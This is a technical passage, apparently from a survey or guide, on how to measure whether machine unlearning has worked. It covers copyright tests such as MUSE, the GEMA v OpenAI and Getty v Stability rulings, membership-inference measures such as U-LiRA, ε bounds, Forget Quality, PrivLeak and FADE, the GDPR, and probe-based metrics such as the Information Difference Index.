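*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separately scores whether a model retains a text's wording, whether it retains the content, and whether it reveals that the text was in its training data. VerbMem prompts the model with the opening of a forget-set passage and uses ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the real one. KnowMem uses ROUGE to score the model's answers to questions about the text. PrivLeak uses membership inference and should be close to zero. *MUSE* also measures how well the model still answers questions about the retain set.

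The table gives some of the 2024 results, which come from models with 7 billion parameters. "NPO with retain training" combines negative preference optimisation with ordinary training on the retain set. Who's Harry Potter trains a second copy of the model further on the books. Then, when the original model generates text, the method lowers the probability of tokens that are more likely under the second copy than under the original.

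| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem, forget set | PrivLeak | KnowMem, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News: retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| News: NPO with retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| News: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Books: original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Books: retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
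| Books: Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

NPO with retain training passes the verbatim test on news but fails the other two forgetting tests. The model stops continuing the articles but still answers questions about them much better than the retrained model does. A newspaper worried only about copying might accept that. However, the retrained model scores 20.8 on VerbMem without having seen the articles, because news articles on the same subject share many words. The unlearned model's score of 1.2 probably means that it no longer continues these openings with normal prose. Gradient ascent is the extreme case, where the model copies nothing but also answers no questions correctly, even about other material.

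Who's Harry Potter comes closest to what copyright requires. VerbMem fell from 99.8 to 18.0, not far above the retrained model's score, while the model kept nearly all its knowledge of the story. But VerbMem is an average over passages, so it would also be 18 if the model recited about 4 per cent of them almost perfectly and matched the retrained model on the rest. A publisher should therefore ask for the distribution of scores and for the passages with the highest scores.

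*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) still treats all three MUSE scores as measures for a "copyright scenario" and counts a lower KnowMem as better. This scoring suits a developer who wants to remove the knowledge, but if copyright is the only concern, it penalises a model for retaining plot information that it may lawfully retain.

A better overall score does not necessarily mean less copying either. *GROM* (2026) reports the best overall score among the unlearning methods it compares on MUSE's news articles, 55.93, against 49.81 for SimNPO. It describes the fall in privacy leakage as the most important change. Its PrivLeak is −3.80, while NPO and a version of gradient ascent with retain training still exceed 100. However, *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the membership test behind PrivLeak can vary widely with the choice of data.

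### If the wrong lies in the output

Which of these scores a developer needs depends on what legally counts as a copy. GEMA, which manages the rights of German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled in GEMA v OpenAI on 11 November 2025 that both ChatGPT's outputs and the lyrics memorised in GPT-4 and GPT-4o were infringing copies. It held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs.

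The prompts were plain requests such as "What are the lyrics to" followed by a song title. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT replied with large parts of the lyrics almost unchanged. Some replies contained invented words, mostly at the beginning or end, but the court held that the songs were still identifiable.

A developer worried about this kind of liability should test with prompts that ordinary users would plausibly type, sample several replies to each, and count near-copies as well as exact ones. VerbMem is a poor substitute because it supplies the opening of the passage, whereas someone looking for song lyrics usually types only the title. A model that refuses a request by title may still continue a pasted first verse, so the developer should run both kinds of prompt and report the results separately.

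A filter that reliably blocks protected text prevents infringing replies, so the test should include the filter. Filters can also matter in litigation. Getty Images, which sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion in London, says it dropped its claim over the generator's outputs because the company agreed to block the relevant prompts. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* doubts that this was the main reason, and considers a block on a limited number of prompts little of a victory for Getty.

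Liability for outputs may spread beyond Germany. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles.

### If the weights are a copy

The filter is irrelevant to the other half of the Munich ruling, which concerns the weights. If the weights are an unlawful copy, controlling the model's replies does not change that. Who's Harry Potter would not help either, despite its good VerbMem score, because it adjusts probabilities during generation and leaves the original weights unchanged.

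OpenAI argued in court that its models produce only probabilities, which random sampling turns into text. The judges nevertheless inferred memorisation by comparing the outputs with the original lyrics, as BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* explains, and GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were. OpenAI is appealing. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the ruling rests on a misunderstanding of the technology, since models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that a user could simply retrieve.

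The Munich court has since taken the same view of music. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the court ordered the music generator Suno to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that a model contains a copy if the original can be extracted from it, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail.

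A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" under British law. She described the model's weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

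Burges Salmon's *getty images v stability ai getty granted permission to appeal* points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures. The London judgment is therefore a weak guide to how a British court would treat evidence that a language model can reproduce a novel. Its conflict with the Suno ruling is also narrower than the direct contradiction The Freelance describes.

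On 16 December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. A central issue is whether something must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that if Getty wins, British law could treat a model as an infringing copy because of how its developer trained it abroad. A perfect extraction score might then be no defence, since the infringement would depend on the training and not on what the model can still produce.

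Under the Munich approach, one long, nearly exact passage produced by a simple prompt is strong evidence that the model holds a copy, while a thousand failed prompts are weak evidence that it doesn't, especially if a filter may have blocked the output. The developer should instead test the bare model, using its token probabilities to run probabilistic extraction on passages from the whole book. The developer should also measure extraction strength, which shows how much of the text a user would have to supply to get the rest.

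These figures need a baseline, because a language model gives almost any passage some probability above zero. At an average probability of 0.5 per token, a 50-token passage would appear about once in a quadrillion tries, too rarely to count as a stored copy. If there is no retrained model for comparison, the developer can use similar passages published after the model's training ended.

Hayes and colleagues set no general threshold for n and p because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may be unacceptable for someone's personal details. For a copyrighted text, a court would have to decide how unlikely reproduction must be before the model's weights no longer count as a copy. The OpenAI ruling relied on lyrics that the model reproduced in response to simple requests, so it leaves open whether a text counts as stored if the model reproduces it only after fine-tuning.

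## Which metrics show that a person's data has been deleted?

A deletion request can require more than a copyright claim, because a model that never outputs a patient's record word for word may still reveal that the record was in its training data. Lee and colleagues explain that anyone who learns that a medical model was trained on a patient's record can connect the patient with the disease. The usual standard for deletion therefore requires the unlearned model to be statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data.

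Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, write this standard with the ε and δ of the earlier definition of approximate unlearning. That definition limits how much likelier any set of models may be under unlearning than under retraining. They add the reverse limit:

Pr(retrained model falls in the set) ≤ e^ε × Pr(unlearned model falls in the set) + δ.

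Together, the two limits mean that retraining and unlearning must be nearly equally likely to produce any given feature an observer might look for in a model, with δ as a small allowance for exceptions. Without the reverse limit, retraining could sometimes produce a kind of model that unlearning never does, and an observer who found one would know that the developer had retrained.

For most methods that work on neural networks, nobody can calculate ε, so testers estimate it by acting as the adversary and trying to tell unlearned models from retrained ones.

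### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest membership inference attack uses the model's loss on a record, which is low when the model predicts the record well. Training lowers the loss on training data, so the attacker picks a cut-off and guesses that every record below it was in the training set. To test unlearning, the tester mixes forget-set records with an equal number of similar records that were not used in training, and counts the correct guesses. Random guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

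A single loss cut-off suits few records, because a model may have a low loss on a predictable sentence it never trained on and a high loss on a string of random characters it did train on. Ordinary membership inference is also poorly suited to testing unlearning, because it separates records the model trained on from records it didn't. An unlearned record fits neither group, and its loss may be higher than that of a record the model never trained on.

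Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, deal with both problems by building a separate attack for each record. Their attack, U-LiRA, adapts an earlier likelihood-ratio attack to unlearning:

1. The attacker draws many datasets that include the record, trains a model on each, and unlearns the record from each model.
2. The attacker trains a second group of models on the same datasets without the record.
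3. For every model, the attacker notes the probability p that it gives the record's correct answer and converts it to a score, log(p / (1 − p)). The conversion makes the scores look more like a bell curve.
4. The attacker fits a normal distribution to each group's scores.
5. The attacker computes the same score for the model under attack and checks which of the two distributions makes it more likely.

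Suppose the scores of the retrained models follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, written N(1, 1), and those of the unlearned models follow N(2, 1). The model under attack scores 2.5. The likelihood ratio is

exp(−(2.5 − 2)² / 2) / exp(−(2.5 − 1)² / 2) = e^(1.125 − 0.125) = e^1 ≈ 2.7.

The score is about 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the record and then unlearned it as if it never trained on the record. An attacker who started with even odds would be 73 per cent sure that the record had been unlearned. But if only one in 100 candidate records was in the forget set, the same score raises the probability from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent.

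### From success rates to ε

Any attack that works puts a floor under ε. Suppose an attack flags 10 per cent of unlearned models (true positives) and 1 per cent of retrained ones (false positives). The flagged models form one of the sets in the definition, so unlearning may produce them at most e^ε times as often as retraining does, plus δ:

0.10 ≤ e^ε × 0.01 + δ.

If an attack flags 10 per cent of unlearned models and 1 per cent of retrained models as unlearned, then with δ = 0, e^ε must be at least the ratio of these rates, 10, so ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. On equal numbers of unlearned and retrained models, this attack is right only 54.5 per cent of the time, but ten of every eleven models it flags are unlearned. An attack can therefore have low average accuracy and still be nearly always right about a few people.

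The two bell curves above behave similarly. The best single cut-off, 1.5, is right 69 per cent of the time. A stricter cut-off that flags 1 per cent of retrained models catches 9.2 per cent of unlearned ones, so ε is at least 2.2. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the lower bound on ε rises to 2.9. A tester needs many models to measure such low rates, because one false alarm among 100 retrained models is already a rate of 1 per cent.

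A successful attack proves that ε is at least a certain size, but a failed attack doesn't prove that ε is small, because the attack may just have been a poor one.

### What per-example attacks found

Hayes and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They trained 256 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets of 200 images for each model. They compared U-LiRA with the best attack they could find that applies one rule to all records. This second attack had an advantage because they trained it on labelled outputs from the model under attack.

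Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78 per cent of the time. Against the two best unlearning methods, the one-rule attack's accuracy fell below 55 per cent, which suggests that little privacy risk remained, but U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times that of the one-rule attack. The one-rule attack therefore understates the remaining risk, but it takes less compute and ranked the methods in a similar order, so it may be good enough for choosing a method.

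The risk also varied from image to image. Every method left some of the forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning. Chance also affected the results. For one image, Hayes and colleagues built 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of the training data. U-LiRA's average probability that the image had been in training was above 90 per cent, but its prediction was wrong on ten of the models. A person's deletion may therefore pass the test on one model by chance.

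People who never asked for deletion can also lose privacy. Many methods repair the model by training it further on the retain set, which can make it memorise those records more strongly. With NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, the attack did better on nearly 70 per cent of the retained images after unlearning than before. A deletion test that covers only the forget set will miss this loss of privacy.

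In the language-model experiment, Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 300 of their own, including invented private facts such as Jane Doe's salary. They then tried to unlearn the added examples in groups of 100. The U-LiRA attack stayed above 80 per cent accuracy on everything except strings of random characters. One unlearning method came close to hiding those strings after two passes through the data, but further passes made the model's loss on them abnormally high, and by the tenth pass the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning.

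Hayes and colleagues then stopped unlearning each string once its probability had fallen to the average for models that never saw it. The probabilities of many strings kept falling anyway, because unlearning the other strings affected them too, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75 per cent of the time.

U-LiRA isn't always the best attack. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and an unlearning method that produced scores with two humps would weaken the attack without protecting anyone. It also assumes that the attacker knows the training procedure and has similar data, which few real attackers do. Hayes and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that privacy is a worst-case property.

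### How the NeurIPS competition scored forgetting

The 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, based its score on the same idea. Entrants had to remove some people's data from a model that predicted age from photographs of faces. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, 1,121 teams took part. The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models.

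For each forgotten photograph, the scoring program tried many rules for separating the two groups of models and kept the one that gave the highest ε. Some rules used one cut-off and others used two. Two were needed because some unlearning methods gave a photograph almost the same confidence every time, while retrained models varied more. When the two distributions have the same centre, separating them takes a pair of cut-offs around the narrower peak.

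The organisers then gave each photograph points, which halved with every rise of 0.5 in ε. A photograph with an ε of 2.3 therefore got a sixteenth as many points as one below 0.5. The organisers averaged the points and reduced the result if the model was less accurate than the retrained ones on retained or new photographs. The entry with the best forgetting score lost the most from this adjustment, perhaps because it deleted 99 per cent of the model's weights.

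Several leading entries beat earlier methods on this score, though their designers had tuned them for it. The contest also exposed a weakness in what was then probably the most common metric, the gap in forget-set accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models. Methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores.

The organisers considered scoring each entry by its worst photograph, but many entries got similar scores that way. An average is useful for ranking methods, but a company answering a deletion request needs the result for the person who made it, and should also report the highest ε.

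### Forget Quality and privacy leakage

LLM benchmarks use cheaper tests with a single retrained model. TOFU's Forget Quality starts from the truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same style, and compute

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the paraphrased right answer.

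The ratio divides the average probability of the wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer, with each probability adjusted for answer length. Suppose a model gives the paraphrase of Jaime Vasquez's birthplace a probability of 0.6 and the wrong cities an average of 0.3. The ratio is 0.5, so the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability. A model with no information about the birthplace should usually have a ratio closer to 1.

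The tester computes this ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the share of each model's ratios at or below every possible value and finds the largest gap between the two shares. Forget Quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. In the original study, none of the four baseline methods scored above the usual threshold of 0.05 when forgetting two authors. With more authors to forget, the models that scored well had become unusable.

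A p-value depends on both the number of questions and the difference between the models. With two authors there are 40 questions, and a largest gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4, which looks like success. With twenty authors there are 400 questions, and the same gap gives about 0.0000002. A high score on a small forget set may therefore mean only that the test was too weak to detect a difference. The test also ignores which question produced which ratio, so a model could retain Vasquez's birthplace and still pass if its other ratios offset that one.

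MUSE's PrivLeak score uses an attack called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the tokens in a passage that the model finds least likely. Text the model trained on usually contains fewer surprises. The tester compares forget-set passages with held-out passages, which no version of the model has seen, and summarises the result as an AUC. The signs of the published scores imply that this AUC is the chance that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar than a random held-out one. The score is

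PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

A retrained model has seen neither the forget set nor the new text, so its AUC should be about 0.5. In the original model, the forget set nearly always looks more familiar than the new text, so the AUC is close to 0 and PrivLeak is close to −100. If unlearning makes the forget set look less familiar than the new text 80 per cent of the time, the AUC is 0.8 and PrivLeak is +60.

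A positive score also indicates a leak. An adversary who suspects that a patient's record was in the training data can compare the model's loss on it with the loss on similar records. If the loss on the suspected record is far higher than it would be on any new record, someone must have trained the model to unlearn it. This explains how a model treated with NPO and retain training could stop reciting news articles and still score 105.8. Lee and colleagues found that only one of the eight methods they tested avoided severe leakage.

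A score near zero can also mislead, as with the broken gradient-ascent model that scored 5.2 on the news articles. If a model's loss is equally high on all news, the loss can't show which articles were in its training data.

### Too many models, too many attacks

The competition's method needs hundreds of retrained models, and Maini and colleagues rejected it for LLMs because retraining that many was impractical. Triantafillou and colleagues' most careful version used 20,480 retrained models to make its estimate 20 times. They acknowledge that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if checking it takes more compute than retraining.

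They found that several cheaper versions, which reuse the same models, ranked the leading methods in the same order. A developer could also test a method thoroughly once and then rely on it for later requests, but would need evidence that it works equally well on new forget sets. The PaLM 2 experiment saved money by fine-tuning every copy from the same pretrained model. That works only for personal data introduced during fine-tuning, and a person's Wikipedia article was probably in the pretraining data.

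Results also depend on the attack. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu and Hu, 2024) proposes treating the evaluation as a cryptographic game between an unlearning method and its attackers. The rules define what the attacker receives and what counts as winning. The resulting metric has provable guarantees that earlier metrics lack, and the paper also offers a practical approximation that takes less computation. The guarantees apply to the game as written, so the developer still has to check that the rules match what a real adversary could do.

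The choice of records also affects the result. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that nearly all evaluations unlearn randomly chosen records, regardless of how strongly the model memorised them. A random sample may contain few of the unusual records that are hardest to hide. EvoMU warns that PrivLeak varies with the choice of data, which is another reason to repeat the test on several samples.

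### Matching answers without matching models

Forget Quality is computed from only a few prepared answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to try to make a model forget two TOFU authors. Forget Quality, reported as a logarithm with zero as the best possible score, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet the model still answered that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer, which it was supposed to have forgotten. An improved score can therefore be misleading, though the example doesn't show that Forget Quality would pass such a model, because −5.03 still corresponds to a p-value well below 0.05.

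Their alternative, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), compares the answers that the models themselves produce. The tester samples 100 answers to each question from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned one, and checks how likely each model finds the other's answers:

FADE = average of log(p_retrained / p_unlearned) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(p_unlearned / p_retrained) over the unlearned model's answers.

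Suppose a retrained model outputs "florist" half the time and "architect" half the time, while the unlearned model outputs "florist" 90 per cent of the time and "architect" 10 per cent. The two averages are 0.51 and 0.37, which add up to a FADE of 0.88. Identical models score zero, and the score has no upper limit.

Cho and colleagues asked models for the profession of a forgotten author's father. The table shows how likely each model was to give some of the answers a retrained model would give. The numbers are negative logarithms of probability, so 1.2 means about 30 per cent and 25.1 means about one in 80 billion. Models A, B and C are retrained models that differ only in their random seeds. DPO is a form of preference training that often led to refusals.

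| Answer | A | B | C | DPO | NPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 25.1 | 1,856 |
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 2,112 |
| A dietitian | 3.4 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 25.9 | 1,736 |
| An accountant | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 1,608 |

A model that was not trained on data about the author makes up a plausible profession. The unlearned models give such guesses tiny probabilities and produce gibberish or refusals instead. None of the five methods that Cho and colleagues tested brought FADE down to the level found between two retrained models, and two moved further from that level as unlearning went on. The result for image generators was similar. One method removed Van Gogh's style so well that a classifier never recognised it, but FADE rose from 108 to 209, compared with about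 2 between retrained models. *TILDE* (2026), a later paper on image generators, reports FADE alongside the usual scores.

The table also shows why using a single retrained model as the reference is risky. Model A assigns "a dietitian" more than 1,000 times the probability that model C does, although neither was trained on the answer. FADE therefore needs several retrained models to measure how much they differ by chance alone.

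A high FADE value doesn't show what an adversary could learn from the difference between the unlearned and retrained models. An adversary can infer from a refusal that the developer has treated this author specially, which matters if the author's presence in the training data is meant to be secret. But a real person may well prefer "I don't know" to an invented profession, even though the invention is closer to what a retrained model would output. FADE is a good test of the formal standard, but a model designed to refuse will probably fail it.

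### The same weights with and without the data

All these tests check a model's output for traces of the data, while some newer metrics, such as the Information Difference Index, check its activations. Thudi and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that even a model's complete weights may not show whether its developer used someone's data.

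At each training step, the model processes a small batch of examples, and the average of their gradients determines how the weights change. Different batches can have nearly the same average. For example, suppose one batch contains two records that would change a weight by 3 and 5, and another contains two that would each change it by 4. Both batches change the weight by an average of 4. A developer who trained on the first batch could therefore present a training log that lists the second, which would produce the same weights without the record that contributed 5. Thudi and colleagues call such substitutes forging examples. Maini and colleagues summarise the result as meaning that, in some situations, an auditor can't verify unlearning even with a record of the weights throughout training.

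Statistical tests can still show that a deletion failed. If a model still answers that Jane Doe earns $68,170, the deletion has failed, whatever is in the log. But passing a test can't prove that the developer deleted the data, because a process that used the data could have produced the same weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that researchers need to redefine unlearning, for example by restricting the training process so that forging examples are harder to find. A regulator checking a company's claim to have deleted data therefore needs evidence about the procedure the company ran as well as a test of the finished model.

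### When the adversary has both models

Even unlearning that perfectly matches retraining can reveal who requested it. Suppose the original model gives Vasquez's birthplace a probability of 0.95 and the retrained model gives it 0.20, while answers about every other author hardly change. Someone who can query both models can tell whose data the developer removed. The formal standard doesn't rule this out, because it compares the unlearned model only with a retrained one, not with the original.

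The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits Chen and colleagues with the first attack of this kind, in 2021. In the version that *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes, the attacker sends the same record to both models, joins their output probabilities into one list, and trains a classifier on such lists. Hiding the probabilities isn't a complete defence, because a 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues, also described in the survey, needs only the label each model outputs.

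*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) tested such attacks on GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Comparing the original and unlearned models identified forgotten data better than ordinary membership inference on the original model alone, so in that experiment a deletion request made a person's data easier to identify.

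The comparison can also expose people whose data stayed in the model. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that an attack using both models identified records that nobody had asked to delete significantly better than existing attacks did. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore replaces the usual two-way guess with a three-way one, in which the attacker must decide whether a record was never in the data, is still there, or was removed.

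An adversary who compares the model before and after deletion is realistic whenever the old model remains available, and even an API customer may have kept the old model's replies. In either case, the developer should run a two-model attack as well as U-LiRA or PrivLeak. Removing many people's data in one update may make it harder to link a change to a particular request, but the developer should confirm this with the two-model attack.

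### What European law asks

The right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only on certain grounds, such as when a person has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data. The company must then act "without undue delay". The article doesn't mention models, retraining or ε, but its deadlines affect testing because a company can't save up requests indefinitely. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people whose requests arrive 31 days apart, so the company has to unlearn the first person's data and then start from the altered model to unlearn the second person's. A method that passes after one deletion therefore needs testing again after several.

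In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that an AI model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. In judging this, regulators must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

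That phrase comes from the GDPR, and it amounts to a threat model. Under the regulation, regulators should consider the cost and time an attempt would take and the technology available. The EDPB adds the context in which the developer releases the model and the other information an adversary may have. It also lists attacks that developers should test for, including membership inference and attempts to make a model repeat its training data.

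The legal test and the statistical standard can give different answers. A model that refuses every question about Vasquez fails the statistical standard because it is easy to tell from a retrained one, but it may satisfy the EDPB if no realistic attack can recover any personal data. A retrained model that can still give Vasquez's birthplace, learned from a newspaper profile, fully meets the statistical standard but holds personal data about Vasquez.

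The right metrics for the same model can also change with who has access to it. The EDPB distinguishes between a model that only a company's employees can use and one that is open to an unknown number of people with unknown methods. The attacker assumed in U-LiRA may be too strong for the internal model, and the developer could reasonably give more weight to attacks through ordinary queries. If the developer later publishes the weights, fine-tuning becomes a means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and the earlier tests don't cover that attack.

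## What do measurements inside the model add?

An API customer sees only the end of a language model's calculation. For each token of the prompt, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a logit for every possible next token. If unlearning changes only the last steps, the earlier layers may still compute the answer it was meant to remove, and anyone who has the weights can look for it in those layers' activations.

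White-box metrics test claims of removal without further training the model. They don't measure what a customer can get from the service.

### Probes, and what they may learn by themselves

A linear probe reads one layer. The tester runs labelled texts through the model, saves the activations h for each, and trains a list of weights w and a number b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. The language model itself doesn't change. For example, the texts could be true and false statements about the birthplaces of TOFU's authors. If a probe trained on the retained authors can also tell "Jaime Vasquez was born in Santiago" from "Jaime Vasquez was born in Lima", the activations probably still carry the fact. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, credit Lynch and colleagues (2024) with using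 probes to detect knowledge that output metrics miss.

A probe can also succeed by learning the answers from its own training labels. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model has 2,048 activations per token, while TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions. A linear probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any labels, so its accuracy on its training examples isn't evidence that the model still holds the answers. Testing it on new sentences about the same authors doesn't help, because the activations contain the name in the prompt and the probe can learn that "Vasquez" goes with "Santiago".

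One control is to give every author a random birthplace and train a second probe the same way. If the second probe predicts the random cities as well as the first predicts the real ones, the first was probably memorising too.

Training a control probe on random labels doesn't control for information that any model would have without the forgotten data. An author's name can suggest a country, for example, and a model never trained on the author's data will represent that country in its activations. The tester should therefore train the same kind of probe on a model retrained without the data and count only the difference between the two probes' results. WMDP has no retrained model, so part of a probe's success there could come from general knowledge of biology or computing.

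Neither control shows that the model uses the information, because a layer can encode a fact that no later layer uses. The only way to test whether the model uses it is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Reading a middle layer as words

The logit lens works without a trained classifier. It applies the model's final step directly to the activations after a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. If "Santiago" is the most likely word after layer 20 of 32 but not after layer 32, the last twelve layers have lowered its rank. Lee, Kim and Jo report that Patil and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to decode supposedly erased facts from middle layers.

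The lens can't memorise labels because it has no parameters to train. But it uses the model's final matrix, which fits the format of the last layer. If unlearning rotates or distorts the middle activations, the lens may fail to recover information that later layers could still use, so a failed reading is weak evidence of removal. Even when the lens recovers the answer, the result still needs to be compared with the retrained model, because "Santiago" is a reasonable guess for any Chilean writer.

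### Passing the output tests by changing one layer

In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) built an unlearning method that leaves nearly all of the model unchanged, to test whether output metrics would detect this. They tried to make an image classifier forget one of the ten classes of photograph in CIFAR-10. They froze every layer except the last, then spent 6.2 seconds training that layer to copy the original model's outputs, but with the logit for the forgotten class set to minus infinity.

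The resulting model no longer recognised the forgotten class, and its accuracy on test images was 95.2 per cent, against 95.6 for the retrained model. Its score on a membership inference attack was closer to the retrained model's than the scores of five published methods were. It came second on a measure of how far its output probabilities differed from the retrained model's.

The one-layer model still didn't match the retrained model. The attack scored 2.1 per cent on the one-layer model and 10.6 per cent on the retrained one, and three methods in the paper's fuller results came closer to the retrained score. The method worked better when the forget set was 500 random images from each class. The attack then scored 77.5 per cent on the one-layer model and 75.1 per cent on the retrained one, and only one other method came closer.

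Jeon and colleagues then tested what the frozen layers still contained. They took models unlearned by several methods, replaced the last layer of each with a random one, and trained only that layer, in effect as a probe, on 2 per cent of the training data (about 1,000 images). The new layer correctly classified over 82 per cent of test images from the forgotten class on models from three published methods, compared with at most 41 per cent on the retrained model.

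The retrained model is a better baseline here than blind guessing, which would get 10 per cent among ten classes. Against guessing, the retrained model's 41 per cent would look like retained information about a class that was left out of its training. That accuracy comes from features it learned on the other nine classes and from the few examples used to train the new layer.

### The Information Difference Index

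Jeon and colleagues' Information Difference Index (IDI) compares two models by how much information their layers contain about which images belong to the forget set. Comparing the models' weights directly would be simpler, but the researchers reject this because chance in training gives even two models trained on the same data different weights.

It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In an even mix of forget-set and retain-set images, the uncertainty about which set an image came from is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mutual information is therefore 0.69 if a layer's activations fully identify the set, and zero if they provide no information about it.

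Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so Jeon and colleagues estimate it. For each layer, they freeze the network up to that point, reset the later layers to random values, and train them to match each image's activations to the right label, "forget" or "retain". The estimate is the average over all images in a batch of

log(match with the image's own label / average match with all the labels in the batch).

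If the batch is evenly mixed and the network matches every image perfectly, the average match is half the correct one, so the estimate is ln 2. The result is a lower bound, because a better-trained network might find more. The IDI adds up the estimates over the layers:

IDI = sum of (unlearned − retrained) / sum of (original − retrained).

Suppose a model has two layers, with estimates of 0.40 and 0.38 for the original, 0.34 and 0.30 for the retrained model, and 0.38 and 0.35 for the unlearned one. An IDI of 0 matches the retrained model and 1 matches the original. Here the IDI is (0.04 + 0.05) / (0.06 + 0.08), or about 0.64, so unlearning has closed only about a third of the gap. The one-layer trick scores exactly 1 because it leaves the original's other layers unchanged.

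On ImageNet, a larger image collection, one method that retrains only the last few layers scored close to the retrained model on the membership attack (10.2 per cent, against 9.4) but had an IDI of 0.70. A method's IDI also varies a good deal between datasets. SCRUB scored −0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.52 on ImageNet, while SalUN scored 0.94 and 0.34. A developer therefore can't use a method's published IDI to predict its score on other data. COLA scored near zero most consistently, but Jeon and colleagues themselves designed it to remove the kind of information the index measures.

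A negative score means that the layers hold less information about the forget set than the retrained model's layers do. As a check, Jeon and colleagues measured an untrained network with random weights, which scored −1.28 on CIFAR-10. A membership attack on activations failed a similar check on CIFAR-100, scoring 53.2 per cent for the untrained network and 52.9 per cent for the retrained one.

A score near zero can hide a problem because the formula adds up the layers, so a surplus in one can cancel a deficit in another. The tester should therefore also look at each layer separately. If there is no retrained model to use as the reference, the paper suggests using another unlearned model, but zero then means only that the two models contain equal amounts of information. The mix of images seems to matter less than the choice of reference. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier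 version of the paper that changing the proportion of forget-set to retain-set images left the ranking of six methods stable.

The published tests use image classifiers, and the index may not suit facts in a language model. Its label records where an example came from, not whether the model has learned anything about it. Any competent model can distinguish a text that names Vasquez from one that doesn't, so the retrained model's layers would contain almost as much information about the label as the original's, and the denominator of the index would be close to zero.

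### Moving activations from one model to another

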